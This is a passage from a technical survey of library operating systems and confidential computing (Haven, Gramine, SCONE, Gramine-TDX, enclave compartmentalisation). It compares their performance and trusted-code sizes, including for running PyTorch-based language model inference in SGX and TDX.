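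SCONE did not support *fork* in 2016, on the grounds that the small services it was meant for did not need it. Kowalczyk and colleagues, who develop Gramine, report that SCONE now advertises support for it. Mystikos, a later library OS, has experimental support. This fits the prediction that thin layers grow, but *fork* is only one feature, and a service that never calls it gains nothing from the extra code.

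Tsai and colleagues conclude from this that "we must not let the perfect be the enemy of the good." They agree that splitting a complex application among several enclaves may improve security, and Graphene-SGX lets developers run a single library in an enclave. But an unmodified program can be protected from the host immediately, and its developers can remove unused code or partition the program later. They also argue that a library OS and a thin layer end up similar in size once both supply the functions the program needs, though this depends a good deal on what one counts.

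"Deploy first, then reduce" is sensible advice, but nothing forces an application's owner to reduce the trusted computing base, and the owner has less reason to do so once the program works in an enclave.

Lift-and-shift also takes some work. Kowalczyk and colleagues call writing the manifest perhaps one of the most challenging steps in adopting Gramine. Gramine now has a tool that takes an existing Docker image (a packaged application), writes the manifest automatically and produces a protected version. Another tool builds protected images for programs in Python, Java and several other languages and frameworks.

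### Speeds measured in 2014 and 2017

No SGX processors existed when Baumann and colleagues tested Haven, so they ran it on an ordinary laptop processor and added delays where SGX would be slow. They estimated that Haven would run SQL Server and a wiki on the Apache web server 31–54% slower than a virtual machine, if each SGX instruction took 10,000 processor cycles or more. They suspected that many customers would accept this slowdown in return for not having to trust the cloud.

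Tsai and colleagues had real hardware, a desktop computer with first-generation SGX:

| Program | Graphene-SGX compared with ordinary Linux |
|---|---|
| Lighttpd web server | about equal at peak load |
| Apache web server, five processes | peak throughput 26% lower |
| NGINX web server | peak throughput 1.5 times lower |
| curl, downloading a large file | 7–61% longer |
| R, 15 benchmarks | less than twice as long for most |
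| GCC, compiling 5,000 lines | 4.1 seconds instead of 0.2 |
| GCC, compiling 500,000 lines | 53.1 seconds instead of 17.2 |

The paper summarises most single-process results as less than a twofold slowdown. The exceptions in R were benchmarks that allocate and free a lot of memory. NGINX performed badly because its single working thread had to wait each time it called the host.

The paper reports that compiling the small file was 18.7 times slower. The GCC compiler starts about five processes for each file, each process needed a new enclave, and creating the enclaves took 3.0 of the 4.1 seconds. For the large file, the paper reports a slowdown of 2.1 times, but its timings show that compiling took about three times as long, so these multiples seem to count only the added time.

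These problems date from first-generation SGX, which made a program reserve all its enclave memory and threads at the start and had little protected memory. Later versions can add memory while the enclave runs, and Kowalczyk and colleagues say that Gramine has basic support for this. The overhead of starting many small enclaves was a weakness of the design in 2017, but the 18.7 figure is a poor guide to Gramine's performance on a current server.

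### SCONE's middle course

SCONE also runs whole applications, but it leaves the kernel's work to the host. Arnautov and colleagues chose this design because of what people run in containers. Most containers hold network services, such as the Redis data store or the NGINX web server. These services communicate over the network, print to a console and use files that nothing else shares, but they don't use other devices directly. Emulating an operating system for them adds trusted code that they hardly use. When the SCONE team tried a Linux library OS, it made the services larger and slower.

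Arnautov and colleagues chose the system call as the boundary, rather than the wider C library interface, partly because system calls already separate parties with different privileges. A kernel has to check whatever a program passes to it. SCONE performs similar checks in reverse, copying the host's results into the enclave and checking that their sizes and pointers are safe before the application sees them.

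These checks don't stop the host from reading a file or a message, so SCONE adds encryption. Whoever builds the container chooses which files SCONE encrypts and authenticates, which it only authenticates, and which it leaves alone. SCONE can also encrypt every network connection with TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol. Redis and Memcached were written assuming that something else in the data centre would encrypt their traffic, and SCONE can do this without changes to their source code.

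Applications must be recompiled to run on SCONE, which links each application and all its libraries into a single file so that the processor measures all the code when the enclave starts. Haven and Gramine run the compiled program as it is, so customers can use them without having the source code.

SCONE gains speed mainly by letting the application make system calls without leaving the enclave. In a small test, leaving and returning for each call cut the number of calls per second by a factor of ten. Instead, the application writes its request into a queue in ordinary memory, and the processor runs another of the application's threads in the meantime. Threads that stay outside the enclave take requests from the queue, carry them out and put the results in a second queue. SCONE then copies each result into the enclave, checks it and resumes the waiting thread.

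With this arrangement, Redis handled 116,000 operations a second, compared with 189,000 on ordinary Linux. When it had to leave the enclave for each call, it handled 40,000. Apache served 38,000 requests a second instead of 48,000. Across four services, throughput was between 0.6 and 1.2 times the original. The comparison slightly favors SCONE, because the ordinary versions of Redis and Memcached had to run a separate program for encryption, which SCONE does not need. The results also come from 2016 hardware and a prototype that did not yet support remote attestation, which a distant customer would need before trusting it.

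### Control without examination

The most serious objection to Haven's argument is that "control" overstates what the customer has. A customer may choose which version of Windows goes into the enclave, but hardly anyone who does so has read the code, and few could. Baumann and colleagues assume that the library OS isn't malicious, while granting that it may contain bugs. That assumption covers only its developers' intentions. Heartbleed was an honest mistake in OpenSSL, which its users had chosen and whose source they were free to read.

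Automation makes it easier to choose an enclave's code without examining it. When a tool writes a manifest from a Docker image, the hashes determine exactly which files the enclave will accept, even if nobody has looked at those files.

One defence of Haven is that the customer already runs this code. In the private data centre, SQL Server runs on a full copy of Windows, with the same bugs, and attackers can reach it through the same network port. Moving it into an enclave leaves those bugs unchanged but means the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider. Code that is too large to trust in an enclave was already too large to trust in the private data centre. The customer can also patch it without waiting for the provider.

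This is a good answer for a company moving an existing service to the cloud. Its weakness is that the cloud's operating system may try to attack the program, unlike the one in a private data centre, so a bug that was harmless before the move, such as mishandling a very high address, can become exploitable. The claim of equal trust therefore rests heavily on the shield, which protects the old code from a hostile host. Haven's shield is tiny next to its library OS, small enough for a determined team to examine closely. A customer who checked the shield thoroughly and took the rest on trust would be in roughly the position Baumann and colleagues intended.

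The answer is also little help to anyone who wants more security than an ordinary server gives. Companies often keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-proof devices that do not usually run general-purpose applications. Moving such a key into a large enclave would make it less secure, because a large enclave offers no more protection than the company's own data centre.

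### Who uses these systems in 2026

Gramine's use is the best documented. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes "broad production adoption" and calls it the leading library OS for moving Linux programs into TEEs without rewriting them. Some enthusiasm is to be expected because the consortium hosts the project, but named users support the description. Kowalczyk and colleagues date the first production release to late 2021, know of at least six companies building products on Gramine, and count more than a hundred research papers that use it.

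The German prescription system, which IBM built, uses Gramine to keep each request's data private and separate from the data of other requests. The start-up Edgeless uses it to secure blockchain infrastructure for banks, and Intel uses it to test SGX processors. Several other uses involve machine learning. For example, OpenFL and ByteDance's Fedlearner use Gramine to protect federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

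Not every company on such lists has a finished product. Kowalczyk and colleagues include JD Cloud among the cloud companies that have built solutions with Gramine, but Gramine's own list of users describes JD Cloud as still "experimenting" with it. Tencent Cloud, by contrast, relies on Gramine for several products, according to the same list.

Haven was a closed-source research prototype, but Drawbridge, the library OS it was built on, went into production in Microsoft's Azure cloud. SCONE is also closed source, so its use is harder for outsiders to judge.

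The enclave versions of these systems all depend on SGX, which Intel is phasing out. Intel has announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026). It will continue support and security updates into the early 2030s but give priority to TDX, its technology for confidential VMs. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets this as an implicit admission that AMD had made the better choice for hosting companies.

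Intel's TDX isolates a full virtual machine, which is close to what Baumann and colleagues described in 2014 as desirable for compatibility. The demand for running whole applications has outlasted the hardware that Haven and Gramine had to work around. Gramine's developers have an experimental version for TDX, and Mona Vij of Intel, one of the designers of Graphene-SGX, has asked the Confidential Computing Consortium for money to make it ready for production.

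## The case for whole applications with smaller kernels and internal isolation

Running a whole application adds to the TCB both the system software it needs and the parts of the application that never use its secrets. Some researchers address these problems without changing the application. They either replace the operating system beneath it with a much smaller one or divide the protected area into compartments so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest.

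Shrinking the operating system has become more important as protection moves from enclaves to confidential VMs, which normally contain a full copy of Linux. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which compares SGX with TDX for running language models, warns that TDX users must trust the VM's entire operating system "rather than just a minimal library OS". Critics of Graphene-SGX in 2017 would have disputed that a library OS is minimal.

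### Gramine-TDX beside Linux

Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Gramine-TDX*, replaced the Linux kernel in a confidential VM with a version of Gramine. Most of them work at Intel, which makes TDX. They compared the result with three Linux kernels:

| Guest kernel | Compiled code (kLoC) | Kernel file (MB) | Points where host input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 (Linux 5.19) | 2,048 | 68 | 15,628 |
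| Linux 5.19 configured for TDX | 2,046 | 56 | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1 configured for Firecracker | 1,067 | 27 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57 | 1.2 | 177 |

Firecracker is Amazon's software for running very small virtual machines. The last column counts the places where the running kernel loads a value that the host could have chosen. An automatic code analyser estimated these counts, so they may include some harmless inputs and miss some dangerous ones.

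Gramine-TDX has about one thirty-sixth as much code as the Ubuntu kernel, but it is larger than the entire 42,800-line enclave that Glamdring produced for Memcached. Whether a library OS enlarges the TCB therefore depends on what it replaces. In an enclave, it adds code that a partitioned program could do without, while in a confidential VM it replaces a kernel that the customer would otherwise have to trust. The table covers only kernels, and the application brings its own libraries in either case.

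The two Linux 5.19 rows also show that code size and exposure to the host can change separately. Configuring Linux for TDX removed 93% of the entry points but almost none of the code. Gramine-TDX's advantage against a hostile host is therefore about sixfold when Linux is suitably configured, rather than the 88-fold in the Ubuntu row. The Linux versions date from 2022, so current kernels would give different counts.

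One badly handled input can be enough for an attack. In the Heckler attack, published in 2024, a malicious host sends the VM an old type of interrupt that programs once used to make system calls. Linux handled it as a real request and executed a system call, which could let the attacker take over the VM. Linux developers have fixed the flaw, and Gramine-TDX ignores that interrupt.

### What Gramine-TDX leaves to the host

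About 40 kLoC of Gramine-TDX come from the existing library OS. Kuvaiskii and colleagues wrote the other 17 kLoC for jobs that a kernel has to do in a virtual machine, such as managing memory and scheduling threads. They estimate that only about 5 kLoC are potentially vulnerable to the host and need security analysis and hardening.

Gramine-TDX is small mainly because it leaves out the file system and the network stack. When the application opens a file, Gramine-TDX sends the request to the host through a queue in shared memory, and a helper program on the host fetches the file. Gramine-TDX then decrypts the contents or checks them against the hash in the manifest. Network traffic goes through a similar helper, but Gramine-TDX does not encrypt it, so the application has to use TLS itself.

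If the host manages the files, the enclave doesn't need the code for a private file system like Haven's, but the host can see which files the application opens.

While the application runs, the host can send data to Gramine-TDX through only nine interfaces: five queues, three regions of device memory and one interrupt. Gramine-TDX reads each control value in the queues once and keeps a private copy, so the host cannot change the value after Gramine-TDX checks it. It accepts only one arrangement of virtual devices and stops if the host presents another. Kuvaiskii and colleagues overstate the result when they write that this leaves the attacker no attack surface to exploit, because they assume that every check is correct. They acknowledge that the host can restart an application with older copies of its encrypted files.

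Attestation works in three steps. The TDX hardware records a hash of the virtual machine's startup firmware, the firmware records a hash of the Gramine kernel, and the kernel records a hash of the manifest. Because the manifest lists the hashes of everything else, a customer who checks the three recorded values has also checked the library OS, the application and its libraries.

### Speed, processes and GPUs

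Kuvaiskii and colleagues tested 11 unmodified applications on Gramine-TDX. Machine-learning frameworks running on CPUs were less than 10% slower on average than on an ordinary machine without virtualisation. The slowdown grew with the number of threads, reaching 24% for PyTorch and 87% for candle, a small framework written in Rust. But Gramine-TDX ran candle at least as fast as Linux did in a TDX virtual machine, so the library OS is probably not the main cause of the 87% slowdown.

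Programs that use files or the network heavily did much worse:

- File copying ran at 5–6% of native speed.
- Memcached reached about 5% of its native throughput.
- The Lighttpd web server reached 6–7% for 10-kilobyte pages and 11–20% for 100-byte pages.
- SQLite took about ten times as long to read a database from disk, but less than 14% longer with the database in memory.

Much of this comes from deliberately simple drivers, such as a file driver that handles one request at a time. Kuvaiskii and colleagues expect tuning the network driver to help considerably. Slow file access should matter less to a model server than to a database, since a model server can load its weights once and keep them in memory. But Gramine-TDX also starts slowly when given a lot of memory. With 64 GB and four processors, it took 17.7 seconds to start, compared with 7.9 for Linux under TDX, although with 1 GB it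 started more than twice as fast as Linux.

Other limits are harder to remove by tuning. Gramine-TDX runs only one process and does not support *fork*. TDX does not allow one protected VM to start another, so in 2024 a cloud customer had to rent a whole physical machine to use Gramine-TDX. It also had no access to GPUs, which ruled out most serving of large language models.

Gramine-TDX does not appear to have gained GPU support since. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose survey runs to February 2026, lists it as active, with monthly development. But the standard instructions for attaching an H100 to a TDX machine still call for an Ubuntu guest. GPU support would also add a driver to Gramine-TDX's trusted code.

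Confidential GPU inference is practical without Gramine-TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* measured about 21% more latency for the Mistral-7B model and 27–30% more for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and *EnclaveX* (2026) presents an end-to-end system for CPU and GPU TEEs. But for now, an operator who wants a protected GPU must usually trust a full Linux guest, so the reduction from 2,048 kLoC to 57 kLoC is mostly unavailable for the largest models.

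### Locking the library OS's own data

A smaller kernel does not fix flaws in the application. Gramine-TDX runs its kernel in a more privileged processor mode than the application, a separation that Gramine lacks in an SGX enclave. But Gramine-TDX's threat model excludes exploitable applications, and a web server with Heartbleed could still leak its own private key.

*EnclaveDom* (Melara, Freedman and Bowman, 2019) divides the inside of an enclave using memory protection keys, an Intel processor feature. Each page of memory gets one of 16 tags, and a register on each processor core determines which pages the current code may read or write, based on their tags. A program can change this register itself in a few dozen processor cycles, so opening and closing a compartment is fast.

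One concern is third-party libraries that developers include without inspecting them. In Graphene-SGX, a malicious or compromised library could alter the library OS's table of open files without making a system call, so a tool that monitors system calls would not detect the change.

EnclaveDom puts two groups of the library OS's file data behind separate tags and has rules for 32 system calls. When the application makes one of these calls, EnclaveDom unlocks only the data the call needs and locks it again when the call returns. If other code accesses the data, the program crashes.

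Melara and colleagues wrote a malicious library to corrupt the table of open files. The attack succeeded on ordinary Graphene-SGX, but EnclaveDom stopped it without requiring changes to applications. The same method could protect an application's own secrets, such as TLS keys, if the developer listed the functions allowed to use them. However, the version for Graphene-SGX protected only the library OS's file data.

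The slowdown varied by system call. EnclaveDom accounted for 0.8% of the time taken by *mmap*, which maps memory, and 6.4% of the time taken to open a file. It accounted for about 50% of the time taken to close a file or look up its details, so those calls took roughly twice as long as they would have without it. Melara and colleagues did not measure whole applications, whose slowdown would depend on how often they make such calls. EnclaveDom's bookkeeping used 1.2 KB of memory.

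The prototype had a serious gap, because any code in the enclave can run the instruction that changes the register. Melara and colleagues suggested scanning the code for that instruction but had not implemented this. They also left Iago attacks and control-flow hijacking to other defences.

### When the operating system changes the tags

*A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more basic problem, which is that the operating system controls the page tables where the tags are stored. Memory protection keys were designed for a trusted operating system, but SGX treats the operating system as a possible attacker.

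Suppose one compartment holds a secret key and another holds a library that an attacker has taken over. The attack goes as follows:

1. The library tries to read the key. The processor blocks the attempt and reports a page fault to the operating system.
2. The operating system changes the tag on the key's page to match the library's compartment.
3. The library resumes and reads the key.
4. The operating system restores the old tag, leaving no sign of the theft.

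Gu and colleagues carried out this attack on a real machine. They also succeeded by having the operating system turn off the protection keys altogether.

LightEnclave requires a change to the processor. SGX already keeps a protected record of each enclave page, including its owner and address. LightEnclave adds the tag to this record. When the processor looks up a page, it compares the tag in the page table with the recorded one and stops the enclave if they differ. The enclave's measurement includes the tags, so a remote customer can check how the developer divided the enclave. The processor also won't run the enclave if the operating system has turned off the keys.

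A trusted monitor inside the enclave manages the compartments. LightEnclave scans their code for instructions that change the register and replaces any it finds. Calls between compartments pass through short pieces of code called gates, which contain such an instruction. An attacker might try to jump straight to it, so each gate loads a secret random number before the instruction and checks it immediately after. A jump that skips the load fails the check.

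Gu and colleagues argue that two mutually distrusting compartments in one enclave are as well protected as two separate enclaves. Calls between them stay inside the enclave, so they do not need the protection against dropped and replayed messages that Panoply had to add.

In one test of LightEnclave, moving OpenSSL's session keys and the code that uses them into their own compartment reduced a server's throughput by up to 2%. In another, isolating the whole SQLite library added up to 4% overhead. LightEnclave also made some programs faster. Starting a process in a new compartment took about 0.03 seconds on the test machine, compared with about 1.8 seconds in a new Graphene-SGX enclave.

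These overheads are partly estimates, because no processor has the required changes. Gu and colleagues ran the software on an existing chip and added 19 cycles to each enclave entry. They checked most of the hardware design in an emulator, but it could not reproduce the tag check during memory access, on which the defence depends. The design also allows only 16 compartments that are protected from one another. Intel is phasing out SGX, so this version is unlikely to reach a product, though Gu and colleagues note that AMD and Arm processors have similar memory keys.

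### Compartments inside confidential VMs

The same concern also applies to confidential VMs. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) points out that these often contain large, vulnerable kernels, and proposes confining untrusted programs inside the VMs. *NanoZone* (2025), which deals with Arm's version of confidential VMs, argues that removing the operating system from the TCB still leaves the application's internal weaknesses, as in a web server that holds many clients' TLS keys in one process. *More Granular, Less Trust* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also on Arm, traces sensitive data through a program, much as Glamdring does, and then protects the data and the functions that handle it from both the operating system and the rest of the process.

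*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results for Intel TDX. It considers a company that processes clients' private data in a confidential VM. The VM protects the data from the cloud provider, but the company controls the program and the guest kernel, and either could leak it. An ordinary enclave within the VM would protect the data from the kernel, but the program inside the enclave could still send it to anyone.

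Erebor restricts what the program can send out as well as who can read its memory. A small monitor starts before the guest kernel, and the client can verify through attestation that the monitor is present. The monitor scans the kernel and loads it only if it contains none of the instructions that control memory mappings and similar functions. The kernel must call the monitor to perform those operations.

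The company's program runs in a sandbox with a library OS based on Gramine. The client sends its data over an encrypted connection to the monitor, which places it in the sandbox. From then on, the monitor kills the program if it makes any system call except through the channel for returning results. The monitor pads the results to a fixed length, so that their size reveals nothing, and sends them to the client.

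Here the library OS makes the isolation possible. A program that cannot make system calls still needs memory, files and threads, and the library OS supplies them within the sandbox. It adds code next to the client's data, but the client does not have to trust that code to keep the data secret.

Five realistic services ran 4.5–13.2% slower than in an ordinary confidential VM. The largest slowdown was for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Eight sandboxes could share one read-only copy of the model, which cut memory use from about 36 GB to 8 GB. The tests used only CPUs, and Zhang and colleagues exclude GPUs and side channels from their design. Their prototype passed data through a debugging interface instead of the planned network connection.

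### Data the large component has to read

Compartments work well when the large component can do its job without seeing the secret. A web server needs OpenSSL to encrypt its messages but does not need to read the key. An application can open files without access to the library OS's file table. In the SQLite test, the server encrypted each value before storing it and decrypted it after retrieving it, so SQLite never handled the unencrypted data.

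PyTorch has to multiply a neural network's inputs by its weights, so even in its own compartment it needs access to the weights, and a flaw in PyTorch could expose them. Isolation can still keep the weights away from the code that parses web requests or writes logs, and it can protect the key that decrypts the stored weights. But an attacker who takes over PyTorch can read the weights without that key. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this general limit of LightEnclave, which does not stop a compartment from passing its own secrets to another.

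Erebor instead lets the large program read the data but controls what the program can send out. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to large-scale computations such as training language models, whose software is large and changes quickly.

This suits a client's private data, because the results go only to the client who supplied the data, but it suits model weights less well. In Erebor, every sandbox that runs the model can read the weights, and each client receives the output of its sandbox. A malicious client who exploited a flaw in llama.cpp could make it copy some of the weights into a reply, which the monitor would then pad, encrypt and deliver. Zhang and colleagues did not try to prevent this, because they were protecting clients from the company that runs the service.

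## How much code must be trusted, from library OS to PyTorch

Anyone who runs PyTorch in an enclave has to trust all of its code. A library OS adds to that code, but how much depends heavily on the method of counting. Tsai and colleagues put the code that Graphene-SGX brings into the enclave at 53 kLoC in one place and 1,348 kLoC in another, and the C library accounts for nearly all of the difference.

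### Haven, and SCONE's trial of a library OS

Baumann and colleagues gave no exact line count for Haven's library OS. Their table lists "millions" of lines and a size of 209 MB, which covers every file in the library OS, though a typical application loads much less. They used SLOCCount to count the shield's code and found 23,095 lines, or 180 kB compiled. By file size, the shield is less than a thousandth of the system software in the enclave.

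Before they settled on SCONE's design, Arnautov and colleagues tested a simple library OS that they built from the Linux Kernel Library, which packages the Linux kernel as a library, and musl, a compact C library. They ran three services on it without SGX and compared them with ordinary processes that used glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The TCB was 6.9 times as large for Redis, 5.7 times for NGINX and 3.8 times for SQLite. Latency was 2.6 to 4.5 times that of the ordinary processes, and throughput was 0.3 to 0.8 times theirs.

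With the library OS, Redis made less than a tenth as many calls to the host as before, and NGINX made about a third as many. But SQLite made three times as many, because the library OS read and wrote the disk in smaller pieces. The interface to the host stayed narrow, with 28 different calls.

Arnautov and colleagues summarised the growth in TCB as fivefold, and this figure became a standard argument against library OSes. It is weak evidence against Graphene-SGX, though, because the trial put the Linux kernel in the TCB, while Graphene's developers wrote a much smaller substitute. Arnautov and colleagues also reported only ratios, without the counts or the unit, so their result can't be compared with later figures.

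### Recounting Graphene-SGX

Tsai and colleagues count 1,348 kLoC for Graphene-SGX. Of these, 1,292 kLoC (96%) are glibc, 34 kLoC are the library OS, and 22 kLoC are the shield and the layer that calls the host. For SCONE they list 187 kLoC, of which 88 are musl and 99 are shields. For Panoply, which has no C library in the enclave, they list only 10 kLoC.

Without the C library, Graphene-SGX has 56,000 lines of code, SCONE has 99,000 and Panoply has 10,000. Graphene-SGX is by far the largest of the three when the C library is included.

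The paper's text gives 53, 97 and 20 kLoC where its table gives 56, 99 and 10. Both figures for Panoply have a basis, since the larger one includes the automatically generated code. The 97 looks like a slip, since Arnautov and colleagues report that size for SCONE's modified C library, not its shields. The text also describes Graphene-SGX as nine times as large as SCONE, but 1,348 divided by 187 is about seven.

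These inconsistencies are minor, and what each total includes matters more. SCONE's shields are mostly a TLS library. An application on Graphene-SGX must supply its own, which the 56 kLoC don't include. In Panoply's tests, the enclave built around OpenSSL held 257 kLoC of application and library code. For a network service that needs encryption, comparing 56 with 99 kLoC therefore understates how much code must be trusted with Graphene-SGX.

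Leaving the C library out of all three totals also favours the two systems that have one in the enclave. Panoply avoids trusting the C library, but as a result its host interface has 254 functions, compared with 28 for Graphene-SGX.

The 1,326 kLoC that Shinde and colleagues counted for Graphene-SGX include 1,157 kLoC of glibc and 119 kLoC of Intel's development kit. But Tsai and colleagues say that Graphene-SGX trusts none of that kit except a small Intel enclave that approves the launch of other enclaves. Without glibc and the kit, 50 kLoC remain, so the two teams largely agree about the size of the library OS itself.

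The claim that Panoply is two orders of magnitude smaller than Graphene-SGX comes from dividing 1,326 kLoC by Panoply's 10.4, which gives 127. The Graphene-SGX figure includes Intel's kit, but the Panoply figure omits it, although every Panoply enclave contains some of the kit's libraries. The Panoply figure also omits its generated code. Adding only the generated code would lower the ratio to about 68.

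It makes more sense to compare whole enclaves, since an attacker can use a flaw in any part of one. Panoply's OpenSSL enclave has 276 kLoC. The same application code with Graphene-SGX and glibc would total about 1,605 kLoC, nearly six times as much. Tsai and colleagues say that Graphene could in principle support musl for programs that don't need glibc's extra features. With musl, the total would be about 401 kLoC, or 1.5 times Panoply's, and the ratio for the other three programs in Panoply's tests would be 1.3 to 1.4. So most of the supposed hundredfold difference comes from the choice of C library, and much of the rest disappears once the application is included.

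Even the size of glibc is uncertain. The three teams counted 1,157, 1,195 and 1,292 kLoC. Lind and colleagues, who made Glamdring, put all of Graphene at 747 kLoC, less than any of the counts for glibc alone, so they presumably counted less of glibc. Shinde and colleagues note that their figure covers the entire code base, including platform-specific code. Much of that code is for other kinds of processor and never runs on an Intel chip.

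Lines of source code are a poor guide to how much of a C library ends up in the enclave. glibc has almost 14 times as many lines as musl, but when Arnautov and colleagues measured the compiled libraries, glibc was only about three times as large, at 4.7 MB to 1.5 MB. They also linked each library into several programs. Linking copies in only the parts of the library that a program refers to. Compared with the musl versions, Apache with glibc was 20% larger and Redis was 3.6 times as large, but SQLite was slightly smaller.

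### From the inference server down to the GPU

Researchers already run AI software in its entirety inside TEEs. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) describes running PyTorch and an Intel extension to it in SGX under Gramine without major code changes. *Confidential LLM Inference* covers complete pipelines for Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters in both SGX and TDX.

An inference server, such as vLLM, usually runs on top of PyTorch to accept requests and schedule the model's work. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) reports that before loading a model, vLLM sets up a web server and imports PyTorch, the Transformers library, libraries that turn text into numerical tokens, and its own plug-ins. With vLLM 0.10.1.1 and PyTorch 2.7.1, this stage took about the same time for every model in a given environment, so choosing a smaller model probably does little to reduce the software the customer has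 to trust.

PyTorch runs on top of the Python interpreter and the C library. A server that uses GPUs also needs NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, a driver, and the GPU's firmware.

*Flashlight* (2022), which presents a small machine-learning library, counts 1,798 kLoC in PyTorch, or 924 kLoC without the tensor library, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. It counts 1,306 kLoC in TensorFlow. The counts cover only the core components and include C, C++, Python and CUDA code as well as build and configuration files. The choice of files matters here too, but undercounting PyTorch and TensorFlow would make Flashlight look larger by comparison.

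PyTorch has almost certainly grown since then. Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, found that its source code had gained about 400,000 lines a year on average. At that rate, PyTorch adds as much code as Graphene-SGX's whole library OS and shield every seven or eight weeks. The average includes a large jump in 2018, when PyTorch absorbed the Caffe2 framework, so typical growth is slower. Still, if the average had held, the 1.8 million lines of 2022 would have passed 3 million by 2026.

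According to *MiniTensor* (2026), the package that users download is 887.9 MB for PyTorch 2.8.0 on Linux and 620.7 MB for TensorFlow 2.20.0. PyTorch's package is more than four times the size of Haven's Windows library OS. MiniTensor, another deliberately small library, is 2.6 MB, partly because it doesn't include the large components needed for GPUs.

Outsiders can't count every line of GPU software because NVIDIA distributes important libraries only in compiled form. Similarly, *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) excludes microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, from its TCB figures because the code isn't public. Published TCB figures usually include only the code that someone could count, so they understate how much code the user depends on.

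The driver need not add as much risk as its full size suggests. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that runs llama.cpp inside a TEE on an Arm processor with a separate AI accelerator. The accelerator's driver runs in the TEE as an ordinary program, without operating-system privileges, and the TEE blocks its access to other protected devices. The user still has to trust the driver with the model's computations, but a flaw in it should not give an attacker access to the rest of the TEE.

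Small inference engines need far less code than PyTorch. *Privado* (2018) ran neural networks in SGX using about 30 kLoC of mathematical and neural-network libraries from Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. For each of ten models, its tool generated a program with only the library code that model needed, which cut the 30 kLoC by about a third on average. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) starts with a 34,865-line program that reads a sensor and runs a small network on a microcontroller. Most of those lines belong to the arithmetic library. The paper's design runs that library outside the most trusted part of the chip, which leaves only 1,523 lines inside it.

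### The library OS's share

The published counts use different methods and come from different years:

| Software | kLoC | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haven's library OS | "millions" | No exact count; 209 MB of files | Baumann and colleagues |
| Haven's shield | 23 | All of it, using SLOCCount | Baumann and colleagues |
| Graphene-SGX's library OS and shield | 56 | No C library | Tsai and colleagues |
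| SCONE's shields | 99 | Mostly a TLS library; no C library | Arnautov and colleagues |
| Panoply | 10 or 20 | Without or with generated code; no C library | Shinde and colleagues |
| glibc | 1,292 | Version 2.19, with the loader and the maths and threading libraries | Tsai and colleagues |
| musl | 88 | Before SCONE's changes | Arnautov and colleagues |
| PyTorch, 2022 | 1,798 | Core components, including build files | *Flashlight* |
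| TensorFlow, 2022 | 1,306 | Core components, including build files | *Flashlight* |
| Torch libraries, 2018 | 30 | Mathematics and neural networks only | *Privado* |
| Microcontroller program, 2026 | 35 | Sensor reading, inference and signing | *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* |

An enclave that runs PyTorch with glibc and Graphene-SGX's library OS contains 3.146 million lines of code. PyTorch makes up 57% of this, glibc 41%, and the library OS and its shield 1.8%. If PyTorch could run on musl instead of glibc, its share would rise to 93% and that of the library OS and shield to 2.9%.

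The main errors in this rough calculation all overstate the library OS's share. It leaves out the Python interpreter, vLLM, the tokenizer libraries and all of the GPU software, and it uses a size for PyTorch that is more than four years old. Growth in the library OS would raise its share, but it doesn't seem to have grown much. Gramine-TDX took about 40 kLoC from Gramine in 2024, close to the 34 kLoC that Tsai and colleagues counted in 2017.

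Someone who agrees with Shinde and colleagues could count glibc as part of the library OS, which would bring its share to 43%. That is reasonable when comparing it with a design like Panoply, but less so with SCONE, which also has a C library in the enclave. PyTorch needs a C library on any system, so the count should depend on whether the enclave or the host supplies it.

For a server built on PyTorch, the application and its libraries make up most of the TCB. Even if the library OS took no code at all, the TCB would shrink by only about 2%. This supports the argument by Tsai and colleagues that large reductions have to come from removing unused library code or splitting up the application. But the library OS is also what allows nearly all of the other code to run in the enclave.

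None of this applies to an ordinary confidential VM, whose Linux kernel of roughly 2,000 kLoC is larger than PyTorch was in 2022.

The result is also different for a small engine. An enclave with musl, the same library OS and 30 kLoC of Torch libraries would hold 174 kLoC. The C library would make up 51%, the library OS and shield 32%, and the engine only 17%. With glibc, the C library would make up 94% and the engine about 2%. The microcontroller program would give nearly the same shares. For programs of this size, a library OS does defeat the purpose of a small enclave, since the supporting code is several times as large as the program itself.

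Today's language model engines, such as llama.cpp and candle, do much more than the Torch libraries of 2018. An engine and its own libraries would have to exceed 56 kLoC to be larger than the library OS and shield combined, and 144 kLoC to be larger than those two plus musl. Somewhere around that size, working on the engine becomes a better way to reduce the TCB than replacing the library OS with a thinner layer.

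### Shipped, loaded and executed code

All these figures describe source code, but not all of that code is loaded into the enclave, and only some of what is loaded ever runs. When Baumann and colleagues started PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program, in Haven, it loaded 124 MB of libraries before it was ready for a command, but touched only 4% of their memory pages, or about 5 MB. Windows normally loads a page when a program first needs it. The SGX features available to Haven made this impractical, so Haven had to load every library in full at the start. The revised version of SGX has an instruction that should allow loading on demand, though Baumann and colleagues hadn't yet tried it.

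A similar gap exists between what is on the disk and what a program opens. *Seekable OCI* (2026) breaks down a typical container image for a web service written in Python:

- 50–100 MB for the operating system's files
- 100–200 MB for the Python interpreter and its standard library
- 200 MB to 2 GB for installed packages
- less than 10 MB for the service itself.

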